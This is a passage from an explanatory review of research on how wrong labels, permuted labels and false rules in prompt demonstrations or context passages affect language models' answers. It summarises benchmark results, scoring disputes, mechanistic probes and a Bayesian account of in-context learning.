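Smaller models generally stayed at or above 50%, as did every size of the original GPT-3, though the largest fell to about chance. PaLM, a family of Google base models, fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a model learned in training emerges as models get larger.

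Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on instructions, never fell below chance, even with all the labels swapped. But it did better than PaLM when the labels were the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar", so it could still learn from demonstrations. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction training strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of words. The effect cannot be equally strong for every kind of instruction training, because text-davinci-002 was also trained on instructions but followed the swapped labels on most questions.

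### Changes that accuracy can miss

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed parts of both accounts in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested open models from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They measured performance at every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as would fit in the prompt, recording both accuracy and the log probability of the right label.

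On film reviews, random labels lowered LLaMA 2 70B's average log probability for the right label by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.6. A fall from 0.90 to 0.54, for example, would not change accuracy, because the right label would still be the most likely one. LLaMA 2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine datasets, and the smaller models nearly always did worse on tasks where they could beat guessing.

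Random labels can lead a model to lower the probability of the right answer even if it has learned that answer. The wrong birth years in Wu and colleagues' list of Nobel laureates can have the same effect.

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues found little effect from wrong labels. The earlier study did not examine probabilities, it used only 16 demonstrations although the effect grows with more, it included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and some of its scores may have been close to chance.

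One study tested whether models can learn a new link between inputs and labels by using a task that could not have been in their training data. The models had to identify who wrote each message in a set of private messages between two of the study's authors. All but one of the models did better than chance. A model could already have a general idea of how writing styles differ, but it could learn which style belonged to which author only from the demonstrations.

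With enough demonstrations using permuted labels, large models and some small ones predicted the swapped labels better than chance. But they remained less certain than with correct labels, and the difference levelled off before the prompt was full. An instruction explaining the swap helped at first, but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. With the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment equally easily, so the difficulty with permuted labels came from their ordinary meanings.

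Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from training, which seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' findings. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as overcoming a preference. Wei and colleagues looked for models that gave the swapped label on most questions, while Kossen and colleagues looked for models that became as certain of the swapped labels as of the correct ones. The results for text-davinci-002 are consistent with both conclusions, because it gave the swapped label 77.5% of the time when all the demonstrations were swapped, but gave the correct label 90.3% of the time when they were correct.

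The position of wrong labels also matters. Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to permuted labels partway through some prompts, and from permuted to correct in others. After equal numbers of each, the models favoured the kind that came later. Two half-correct prompts with the same demonstrations can therefore have different effects if the order differs.

### Copying the error

A drop in accuracy could mean that wrong labels confuse a model or that it copies them. To find out which, Halawi and colleagues compared permuted, random and half-correct labels on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts, each with newly drawn demonstrations and a new permutation. They chose demonstrations so that each label was equally likely, and measured calibrated accuracy. Missing common labels are therefore less of a problem for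 their results than for Yoo and colleagues'.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average calibrated accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. The gap was 15 points for random labels and 12 points for half-correct labels. Consistently wrong labels thus lowered accuracy about twice as much as labels that were wrong only some of the time. For most datasets, the gap between correct and permuted labels grew with the number of demonstrations.

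GPT-J's drop in accuracy was not typical. Permuted labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 61.7% to 45.2%. They lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a smaller model whose prompts held at most 20 demonstrations, from 54.2% to 42.0%.

To distinguish copying from confusion, Halawi and colleagues used the nine datasets with more than two labels. Suppose the possible labels are "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Technology", and every sports story in the prompt is labeled "Business". A model that copied the error would also label a new sports story "Business", while a confused model would often choose "World" or "Technology". GPT-J chose the wrong label used in the demonstrations more often as demonstrations were added, and by 40 demonstrations it did so at twice its initial rate.

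This is good evidence that GPT-J learned the wrong rule, at least in part, but it does not show that every additional error was a copy. On a task with four labels, a model that began at chance (25%) would reach only 50% if the rate doubled, so it would still give some other answer half the time.

### How far the findings fit together

Three of these studies tested GPT-J, so differences in model size and training cannot explain why their results for it differ. The table shows how much GPT-J's performance on classification tasks fell on average when random labels replaced correct ones in the demonstrations.

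| Study | Demonstrations | Scoring | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 16 | Channel method, F1 | 5 points |
| Yoo and colleagues | 16 | Direct method, F1 | about 13 points |
| Yoo and colleagues | 16 | Direct method, accuracy | about 18 points |
| Halawi and colleagues | 40 | Calibrated accuracy | 15 points |

The choice between accuracy and F1 matters most when one label is much more common than the others. In Yoo and colleagues' study, GPT-J classified 87 online comments for racial hatred. Its accuracy fell from 78.2% with correct demonstration labels to 55.2% with random ones, while its F1 stayed at about 44. With correct labels, GPT-J gave the same answer for every comment, which was right for 78.2% of them. Random labels made its answers vary, which lowered its accuracy even though it had not been able to tell hateful comments from the rest with correct labels either.

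The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring method and the choice of datasets. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method made GPT-J less sensitive to wrong labels. Min and colleagues also tested the direct method, but they report that GPT-J did little better than guessing on many of their classification datasets when they used it. Halawi and colleagues corrected for label preferences, which tends to reduce the loss, but used more demonstrations, which tends to increase it.

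The role of model size is less clear. Wei and colleagues found that larger models followed permuted labels more. But Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity stopped rising at about 6 billion parameters, and in Halawi and colleagues' tests GPT-J lost more accuracy than GPT-NeoX, which is over three times as large. Size may matter mainly because larger models are better at the tasks and at learning from demonstrations. If so, predicting how much accuracy a particular model will lose also requires information about its training and the task.

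Wrong labels also lower performance more when the demonstrations resemble the question. Most of the studies chose their demonstrations at random. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, got much better results by choosing the 16 demonstrations closest in meaning to each test question. With these demonstrations, random labels lowered performance significantly on almost all the datasets they examined. One exception was RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

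A likely reason is that the label on a similar input is more informative. If a prompt contains a review almost identical to the one being classified, a model can do well by repeating that review's label, but repeating a wrong label will give a wrong answer. Many systems search a database for demonstrations similar to the user's question, so errors in the database could do more harm than average results with randomly chosen demonstrations suggest.

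### Tests on newer models

Recent studies of small open models confirm that consistently wrong labels can greatly lower accuracy. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification datasets. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight demonstrations.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Permuted labels |
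|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 60.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On film reviews, correct demonstrations added only two points to an already high score, while permuted ones lowered it by 43. A single permuted demonstration lowered scores on the sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so most of the loss came as the number rose to eight. On QQP, even permuted demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points over zero-shot. The model evidently benefited from something in them other than the pairing of inputs and labels, as Min and colleagues would expect.

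Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations cannot make models of this size adopt reversed meanings. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But the study counts an answer towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the permuted label. These always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the permuted labels perfectly. A more useful measure is how often the model gave the permuted label, which was 52.6% of the time on the film reviews. Eight permuted demonstrations stopped it from relying on the labels' usual meanings but did not make it reliably reverse them.

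Krishna Kumar's results also suggest that a few permuted demonstrations may confuse a model more than they teach it the wrong rule. On AG News, the model was wrong on 56.1% of the questions but gave the permuted label on only 20.8%. The permuted label thus made up 37% of its errors, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong labels. On SNLI the share was 52%, compared with 50% by chance, but on MNLI, a similar task, it was about 66%. Halawi and colleagues found clearer copying with 40 demonstrations, so errors may follow the wrong rule more consistently as the number of demonstrations grows.

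Other recent work also finds that models do not readily adopt reversed labels but can learn them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more demonstrations to adopt reversed labels for financial news than to take on a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "No" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "Yes" when it did not. It did badly with demonstrations alone and much better when the researchers also fine-tuned it.

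*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models that depart partly or wholly from the transformer, the standard design for language models. Two of them, with just over a billion parameters each, gained little from correct demonstrations but did much worse when all the labels were wrong. They also learned, to some extent, to give reversed labels, which is further evidence against the idea that small models ignore such labels.

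Label errors can be even more damaging when every demonstration has the same label, as Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation*. In the main task, the model had to match a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" with "dog" or "cat". Liu tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using eight demonstrations. With a balanced mix of labels, the models chose "dog" over "cat" for 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions. When every demonstration was labeled "cat", they chose "dog" for at most 12%, and four of the six never chose it. However, Liu also reports that random labels did little harm, as in Min and colleagues' study.

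Keeping one correct label can make a large difference. Qwen3 8B recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. One explanation may be that eight "cat" labels are consistent with a task whose answer is always "cat", and a single "dog" rules that out. Liu prefers the explanation that models restrict their answers to the labels they have seen. In support of this, when the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

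The format of the demonstrations may also affect the result. Instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the demonstrations as plain text, but the gap for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was only 18 points in the chat format it was trained on. The chat format did not have the same effect in every model family. Neither Liu nor Krishna Kumar tested models above 12 billion parameters or let a model reason before answering, so their figures are a poor guide to how much wrong labels would affect the largest current models.

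## Demonstrations that teach a false rule

Demonstrations can contain errors other than wrong labels. If every worked example in a prompt uses the same wrong formula for force, a model can apply that formula to the next problem or use the physics it learned in training. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) follows an earlier survey in calling this a context-memory conflict, because the prompt contradicts what the model learned. Permuted labels create the same kind of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, the demonstrations contradict each other, for example when seven use addition and one uses subtraction. The wrong birth years in Wu and colleagues' list of Nobel laureates created both kinds of conflict, because they contradicted the model's training and broke the pattern of the other pairs.

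### A benchmark of false theories

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark for studying the first kind of conflict. It has 3,500 short-answer questions, 500 each in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. The questions are based on 700 false theories, five for each. Li and colleagues adapted 200 of the theories from online pseudoscience and invented the other 500 in the same style. Each theory is precise enough to give a definite answer to each of its questions, and that answer always differs from the true one.

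In one prompt, a user claims to have discovered a law of mechanics. The user says that every moving object has a "motion force", that this is its actual average net force, and that it equals mass × final velocity ÷ time. In standard physics, average net force is mass × *change* in velocity ÷ time. The user gives three demonstrations that follow the claimed law, then asks for the actual average net force on a real object.

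| | Mass | Velocity | Time | User's law | Standard physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 N | 2 N |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 N | 4 N |
| Demonstration 3 | 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 N | 17.5 N |
| Question | 4 kg | 12 to 18 m/s | 3 s | 24 N | 8 N |

The demonstrations give only the answers from the user's law. If the model answers 8, Li and colleagues count it as a Reality answer, and if it answers 24, as a Context answer. Anything else counts as Other. Their main measure leaves out the Other answers:

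> Reality Rate = Reality answers ÷ (Reality answers + Context answers)

This keeps unrelated mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, from counting as evidence that the demonstrations misled the model. The table shows the results for six recent models.

| Model | Reality | Context | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
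| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer more often than the false one. The true rules come from school and undergraduate textbooks, so these models probably know most of them. But Li and colleagues do not report how the six models answered the same questions without the false theories, so the table does not show how many correct answers each model lost because of them.

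### What the demonstrations contribute

Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompt when testing smaller Qwen3 base models. Removing the demonstrations but keeping the user's statement of the theory raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.83 points. Removing the statement but keeping the demonstrations raised it by only 7.53 points, and removing both raised it by 43.82. So compared with the bare question, the demonstrations alone lowered the rate by about 36 points and the statement alone by about 14.

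This is partly because they are base models. After three answers that follow one rule, another answer that follows it is a likely continuation. Their Reality Rates with the full prompt were roughly 24% to 28%, so a gain of 43.82 points brings them to only about 70% on the bare questions. Some of their wrong answers therefore reflect gaps in their knowledge, not the influence of the prompt.

Larger Qwen3 models were no better at resisting the false rules. Accuracy on ICLEval, a test of ordinary in-context learning, rose from 44.85% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 72.25% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Li and colleagues describe an overall trend of resistance falling as size increases. But the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had Reality Rates of 27.66% and 27.51%, almost the same as the smallest model's, so the decline comes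 mainly from the largest model. The results better support the weaker conclusion that a larger model can be much better at learning from demonstrations without being better at recognising when to ignore them.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the 4-billion-parameter base model. They searched its later layers for neurons (the individual units of a layer) that were more active when the prompt included demonstrations and that pushed the output towards the false answer. They then tested these neurons on 209 theories not used in the search. They gave the model the full prompt but replaced the neurons' activations with those from the same prompt without demonstrations.

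Replacing 50 neurons multiplied the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's by about 1.07 on average (an increase of 0.069 in the log of the ratio), measured at the first token where the answers differ. A false answer that was three times as probable as the true one would still be about 2.8 times as probable. Replacing randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The 50 neurons therefore seem to contribute to the false answers, but they account for very little of the demonstrations' influence.

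### Is following the rule an error?

Li and colleagues treat 24 as wrong because the question is about the actual force on a real object. Their prompts hint that the rule may not apply, for example by presenting it as the user's own theory, but never state that the rule is false or tell the model to ignore it.

The wording of the mechanics example is ambiguous. The user defines motion force as the "actual average net force" and says that the law applies to real objects. The question then uses the same phrase, after three demonstrations in which it meant the quantity from the user's law. A student could reasonably answer 24 while knowing that the law is wrong.

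The most helpful reply would explain that the user's law gives 24 N but the real force is 8 N. When a response contains both numbers, the scoring program looks for the model's conclusion near the end, and if both appear there too, it counts the later one. It would therefore wrongly count a reply that ends "8 N, not 24 N" as a Context answer. Li and colleagues checked the program against human judgements of 100 responses that contained both answers. It matched the human judgement on all 43 Context answers but on only 47 of the 54 Reality answers, so it may slightly understate the Reality Rate of models that discuss both.

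Li and colleagues do not state whether the six recent models reasoned before answering. Reasoning first could affect the scores considerably, because it may help a model detect the conflict.

Changing the instructions can help separate a model's knowledge from its interpretation of the task. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five instruction-tuned models on factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each prompt began with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

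The model at 6% had evidently followed the false sentence because of how the prompt set the task. The model at 71% may not have followed the instruction, or it may not have learned many of the answers, since some questions were about obscure works. These prompts contained a false statement and no demonstrations, so the result may not apply to FakeContext-Bench. A similar test on that benchmark would be to tell the models to use standard science and count how many Context answers remained.

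Some benchmarks instead reward models for following the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write material for *CL-bench* that models could not have learned in training. Some of it changes scientific definitions or historical events, and the models have to follow the changed version. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and many failures came from ignoring the material in the prompt. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) gives an example from shogi, or Japanese chess. The standard rules forbid dropping a pawn into a column that already contains one of your own unpromoted pawns. The prompt allowed two pawns in a column, but Claude Opus 4.6 applied the standard rule, and its answer was marked wrong.

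A model that always answered from its training would do well on FakeContext-Bench and badly on these tests. To do well on all of them, a model has to determine from the prompt which rule applies. *MMCL-Bench* states its rule as part of the task, while FakeContext-Bench presents the rule as one person's theory about the real world. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) illustrates that a model's answer can depend on how much authority the prompt gives a claim.

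The low scores on FakeContext-Bench are therefore weak evidence that the models lack scientific knowledge, but better evidence that they often leave a user's false theory uncorrected. This is a weakness for someone who wants to know the force on an object, even if the model answered the question as it interpreted it.

### Training models to reject a false rule

Li and colleagues propose a training method called jurisdiction in-context learning, or J-ICL. It uses sets of prompts that share a question but differ in whether the demonstrated rule applies. In one set, the task is to count the letter "a" in a sentence, and the right answer is 6. One prompt demonstrates correct counts. In the other, every demonstrated count is one too high, and the prompt comes with an explanation that this is someone's private correction and an instruction to use ordinary counting. The model learns to answer 6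 in both cases.

Li and colleagues compared J-ICL with two methods that train models to use demonstrations better. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented with demonstrations, and symbol tuning replaces ordinary labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to rely on the demonstrations. The table gives each model's Reality Rate.

| Base model | No extra training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
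|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

MetaICL and symbol tuning lowered the Reality Rate of all four models, sometimes greatly. J-ICL raised it for three and barely changed it for Qwen3 4B. J-ICL also raised accuracy on ordinary in-context learning by an average of 5.84 points, so the models had not simply learned to ignore demonstrations. When Li and colleagues left out the training prompts whose rule did not apply, Qwen3 8B's Reality Rate fell to 17.25%, well below where it was before training.

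The training prompts sometimes describe a false rule as private or not yet in use, so a model might learn to reject any rule with such a description. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that described the same rule as private in one version and official in the other, with both versions stating that the rule applied to the question. After J-ICL, Qwen3 8B gave the same answer to both versions in 96.77% of the pairs, which is evidence against this shortcut.

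Even the best retrained model gave more Context answers than Reality answers. Training a model to resist false rules can also make it worse at learning from valid ones. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, Qwen3 4B reached a Reality Rate of 38.75%, but its accuracy on ordinary in-context learning fell from 67.21% before the extra training to 65.29%.

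### One wrong demonstration among correct ones

To study inter-context conflicts, Jiao and colleagues chose tasks that models could not do from prior knowledge. In one, the model has to work out what operation a question mark stands for:

> 8 ? 6 = 14
>
> 3 ? 5 = 8
>
> 7 ? 2 = 5
>
> 9 ? 4 = 13
>
> 6 ? 3 = ?

Three of the four demonstrations use addition, so the expected answer is 9. The third demonstration uses subtraction, which would give 3. In the other task, the model learns invented words for colours and objects. For example, "zandolex" might mean purple in three demonstrations and blue in the fourth.

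Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, the models scored 3% to 8% on the invented words and 32% to 42% on the arithmetic task, where guessing among the three possible operations would be right about a third of the time. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82% to 99% across the two tasks. Errors after a wrong demonstration therefore show how a model handles conflicting evidence in the prompt, not whether it learned the answer in training.

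One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. The models still lost accuracy when the other seven demonstrations were correct. This happened even though the prompts told the models to think step by step and the Qwen3 models ran in their extended thinking mode.

A model that started from perfect accuracy and followed the rule of one demonstration picked at random would lose 25 points with one wrong demonstration in four, about 17 with one in six and 12.5 with one in eight. The average loss of 16 points is in this range, so on average the models did no better than if they had chosen this way. To be right every time, they would have needed to follow the majority of the demonstrations. The worst loss, 58 points, is much larger than any of these figures, so at least one model sometimes gave the wrong demonstration far more influence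 than its equal share.

Most of the new arithmetic errors came from applying the minority rule rather than from general confusion. Among the questions that a model answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, the new answer matched the minority rule 81% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. If the models had chosen at random between the two wrong operations, about half of the new answers would have matched.

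The position of the wrong demonstration also mattered, even though every demonstration provided the same amount of evidence. A test that puts the error in only one position can therefore overstate or understate the error's usual effect.

### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect which operations appeared in the demonstrations. When one demonstration was wrong, the probes found signs of both the correct and the wrong operation, most clearly from the early to middle layers. The researchers then used the logit lens on prompts that asked the model to name the operation, and neither operation had much probability until the late layers. In one late layer, the wrong demonstration lowered the correct operation's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong one's from 0 to 0.22. The model therefore encoded information about both rules well before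 either became a likely prediction.

They next looked for the attention heads involved. An attention head is a component that gathers information from other tokens in the prompt. Jiao and colleagues searched for two types:

- Vulnerability heads give some demonstrations much more weight than others, and their output changes sharply when one of those demonstrations is wrong. They occur mainly in the early to middle layers.
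- Susceptible heads, found mainly in the late layers, favour the correct rule much less strongly after a wrong demonstration.

The researchers disabled 5, 8 or 10 of these heads at a time to test whether the heads help cause the errors. The table shows each model's largest improvement in accuracy on the arithmetic task with a wrong demonstration.

| Model | Without vulnerability heads | Without susceptible heads |
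|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

These are relative improvements, so an 11.1% gain would take a model from 60% to about 67%. Disabling randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy by 0.4% to 4.9%, which supports the claim that the selected heads contribute to the errors. But the gains are modest, and taking the best result for each model makes them look larger. The selected heads account for only part of the errors, especially in Qwen3 4B.

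Some of the heads seem to play a similar role in both tasks. In Qwen3 4B, the arithmetic and invented-word tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads, but only 4 of their 20 most vulnerable heads. Disabling ten susceptible heads identified with the invented words improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by an average of 3.8% across the models.

### False passages and false demonstrations

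A false passage misleads a model more directly than a false demonstration because the passage states a wrong answer to the question being asked. A demonstration answers a different question, so the model has to infer the false rule and apply it to reach the wrong answer.

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of misleading passages with 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. A false passage gives the rate on that date as $5.15. Another passage is true but out of scope, because it gives the rate on 1 January 1998, which was $5.15. In other questions, the out-of-scope passage is about a different place, or about something else with the same name. The false and out-of-scope passages support the same wrong option, and the model can also choose "Insufficient information".

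Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. They first asked each question without a passage and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The table gives average results for these questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct answer | Answer the misleading passage supports | "Insufficient information" |
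|---|---|---|---|
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Out of scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Correct, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False, then correct | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |
| Correct and out of scope, in either order | 98.8% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |

Because the models had already answered these questions correctly, the table measures the harm more directly than the scores of the six recent models on FakeContext-Bench. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, though. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, keeping only those that a model answered correctly with the options in each of three orders. Even on these questions, which the models seemed to know, 57.9% of answers followed the false passage, compared with 71.1% under the original rule.

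The out-of-scope average depends heavily on one model, OLMo 2 13B, which chose the wrong answer 72.8% of the time after an out-of-scope passage, while the other five averaged 20.6%. On the same sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each out-of-scope passage applied to the question. The models correctly said that it did not in only 62.4% of cases. Even when a model had judged a passage correctly, it still followed that passage 20.3% of the time when it had to answer the question.

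Adding a correct passage to the prompt removed nearly all the harm from out-of-scope passages, probably because the two do not contradict each other. Nebraska can have one minimum wage in 1997 and another in 1998. When the prompt paired a correct passage with a false one that contradicted it, the models often answered from whichever came first. The wrong answer is hard to defend as a fair reading of the prompt when the model has answered the question correctly before and the correct passage is also in the prompt.

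Models could be giving more weight to information near the question, which would explain both the advantage of the first passage and Kossen and colleagues' seemingly conflicting finding that later demonstrations have more influence. Wang and colleagues put the passages after the question, so the first passage was closest to it. Demonstrations normally come before the question, so the last one is closest. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation by moving the question.

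They also told the models to use only passages that applied to the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. When the passage was out of scope, the share of misleading answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Most responses were now "Insufficient information", as the instruction required, even though the models had answered the same questions correctly without a passage. With a correct passage alone, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% across all 959 questions.

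## Why models follow wrong demonstrations

Researchers have two main explanations for why wrong demonstrations mislead a model. One is that the model uses the demonstrations to infer what kind of text it is continuing, so wrong answers make it more likely to produce more wrong answers. The other is that some of its attention heads copy labels from the demonstrations into the answer, whether or not the labels are right.

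### Inferring where the text came from

Most documents keep to one topic and one form. A list of short biographies may give each person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that can infer the kind of list from the first few entries will predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that in-context learning comes from this ability. They use the term latent concept for the hidden property that the parts of a document share. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the first two sentences point to a concept that links names with nationalities.

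The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt:

> P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last term comes from Bayes' rule. Each concept starts with a prior probability, which reflects how common it was in training, and becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicts the demonstrations.

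Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this process settles on the right concept as demonstrations accumulate. Leaving the priors aside, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one is

> relative weight = exp(n × r)

where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average difference in log probability per demonstration. If r is −0.5, the rival's relative weight falls to about 0.02 after eight demonstrations. The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump adds an error to r. The proof requires the evidence inside each demonstration to outweigh this error. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training text.

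To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned from demonstrations and did better with more and longer ones, but demonstrations of concepts absent from training did not help. Demonstrations also did not help networks trained on text from a single concept or on text with random transitions between tokens.

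Longer demonstrations help because the inputs are also evidence of the task. This may explain why random labels often do little harm. A series of film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", looks like sentiment classification even if the labels don't match the reviews. A Stanford AI Lab blog post connects the theory to Min and colleagues' experiments on random labels.

### An example with two labellers

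Consistently wrong labels are evidence that the labeller is reversing them. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's training text contained two kinds of labeller for a task with two labels. A reliable labeller gives the right label 95% of the time, and a reversed labeller gives the wrong one 95% of the time. Before reading any demonstrations, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the labeller being reliable and 0.05 to the labeller being reversed.

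The odds of "reversed" start at 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. A wrong label is 19 times as probable from the reversed labeller as from the reliable one, so each wrong demonstration multiplies the odds by 19. After k wrong demonstrations and no right ones, the odds are 19^(k−1) to 1. The chance that the next label is correct is

> P(correct) = 0.95 × P(reliable) + 0.05 × P(reversed)

| Wrong demonstrations | Odds of "reversed" | Chance that the next label is correct |
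|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19 to 1 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 361 to 1 | 0.052 |

After two wrong labels, a model that predicted in this way would almost always give the wrong answer for the film, because it would be correctly predicting what this labeller is likely to write next. The example explains why permuted labels do more damage than random ones, and why the damage grows with the number of demonstrations.

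Real models need far more than two wrong demonstrations, but a stronger prior could explain that. If demonstrations of new concepts don't help, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment, it is harder to explain how models learn the reversed rule at all, because few documents can contain film reviews with consistently reversed labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar parts, such as a known meaning and a known operation like copying or reordering. Swapping two labels could be another such operation.

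### Where the example goes wrong

Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong demonstration in eight was enough to lower accuracy, but in the example a single error among many correct demonstrations should hardly matter. If the two labellers have equal priors, seven right labels and one wrong one give odds of 19^6, or about 47 million to one, in favour of the reliable labeller. The chance that the next label is correct is then 0.95, the same to several decimal places as after eight right labels.

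Comparing half-correct labels with random ones reveals another problem. When exactly half the labels are correct, the right and wrong labels cancel, so the odds return to their starting point and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.905. Random labels seldom split evenly. With 40 of them, even a small majority of wrong labels makes "reversed" the more likely hypothesis, and the predicted chance of a correct answer, averaged over all possible sets of labels, is only about 0.56. The two conditions should therefore differ by about 35 percentage points, but Halawi and colleagues found a difference of only 3 points for GPT-J, although many of their tasks had more than two labels.

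Adding a third labeller, who guesses, would remove most of this predicted difference. If four of eight labels are right, the evidence favours the guesser over the reliable labeller by 767 to 1. But the prediction then depends heavily on which labellers a researcher includes, and adding enough of them can fit almost any result.

The example also predicts a sudden change in accuracy once more than half the labels are wrong. When Halawi and colleagues made 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels wrong, GPT-J's accuracy moved smoothly between its values for all-correct and all-wrong prompts. This is weaker evidence against the example than it seems, because they averaged over many datasets, and sharp changes at a different point in each would look smooth in the average.

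The order of the demonstrations is a more basic problem for the theory. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so moving a wrong label should not change the example's prediction. But Kossen and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both found that position matters. Even in Xie and colleagues' small networks, whose training text matched the theory, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

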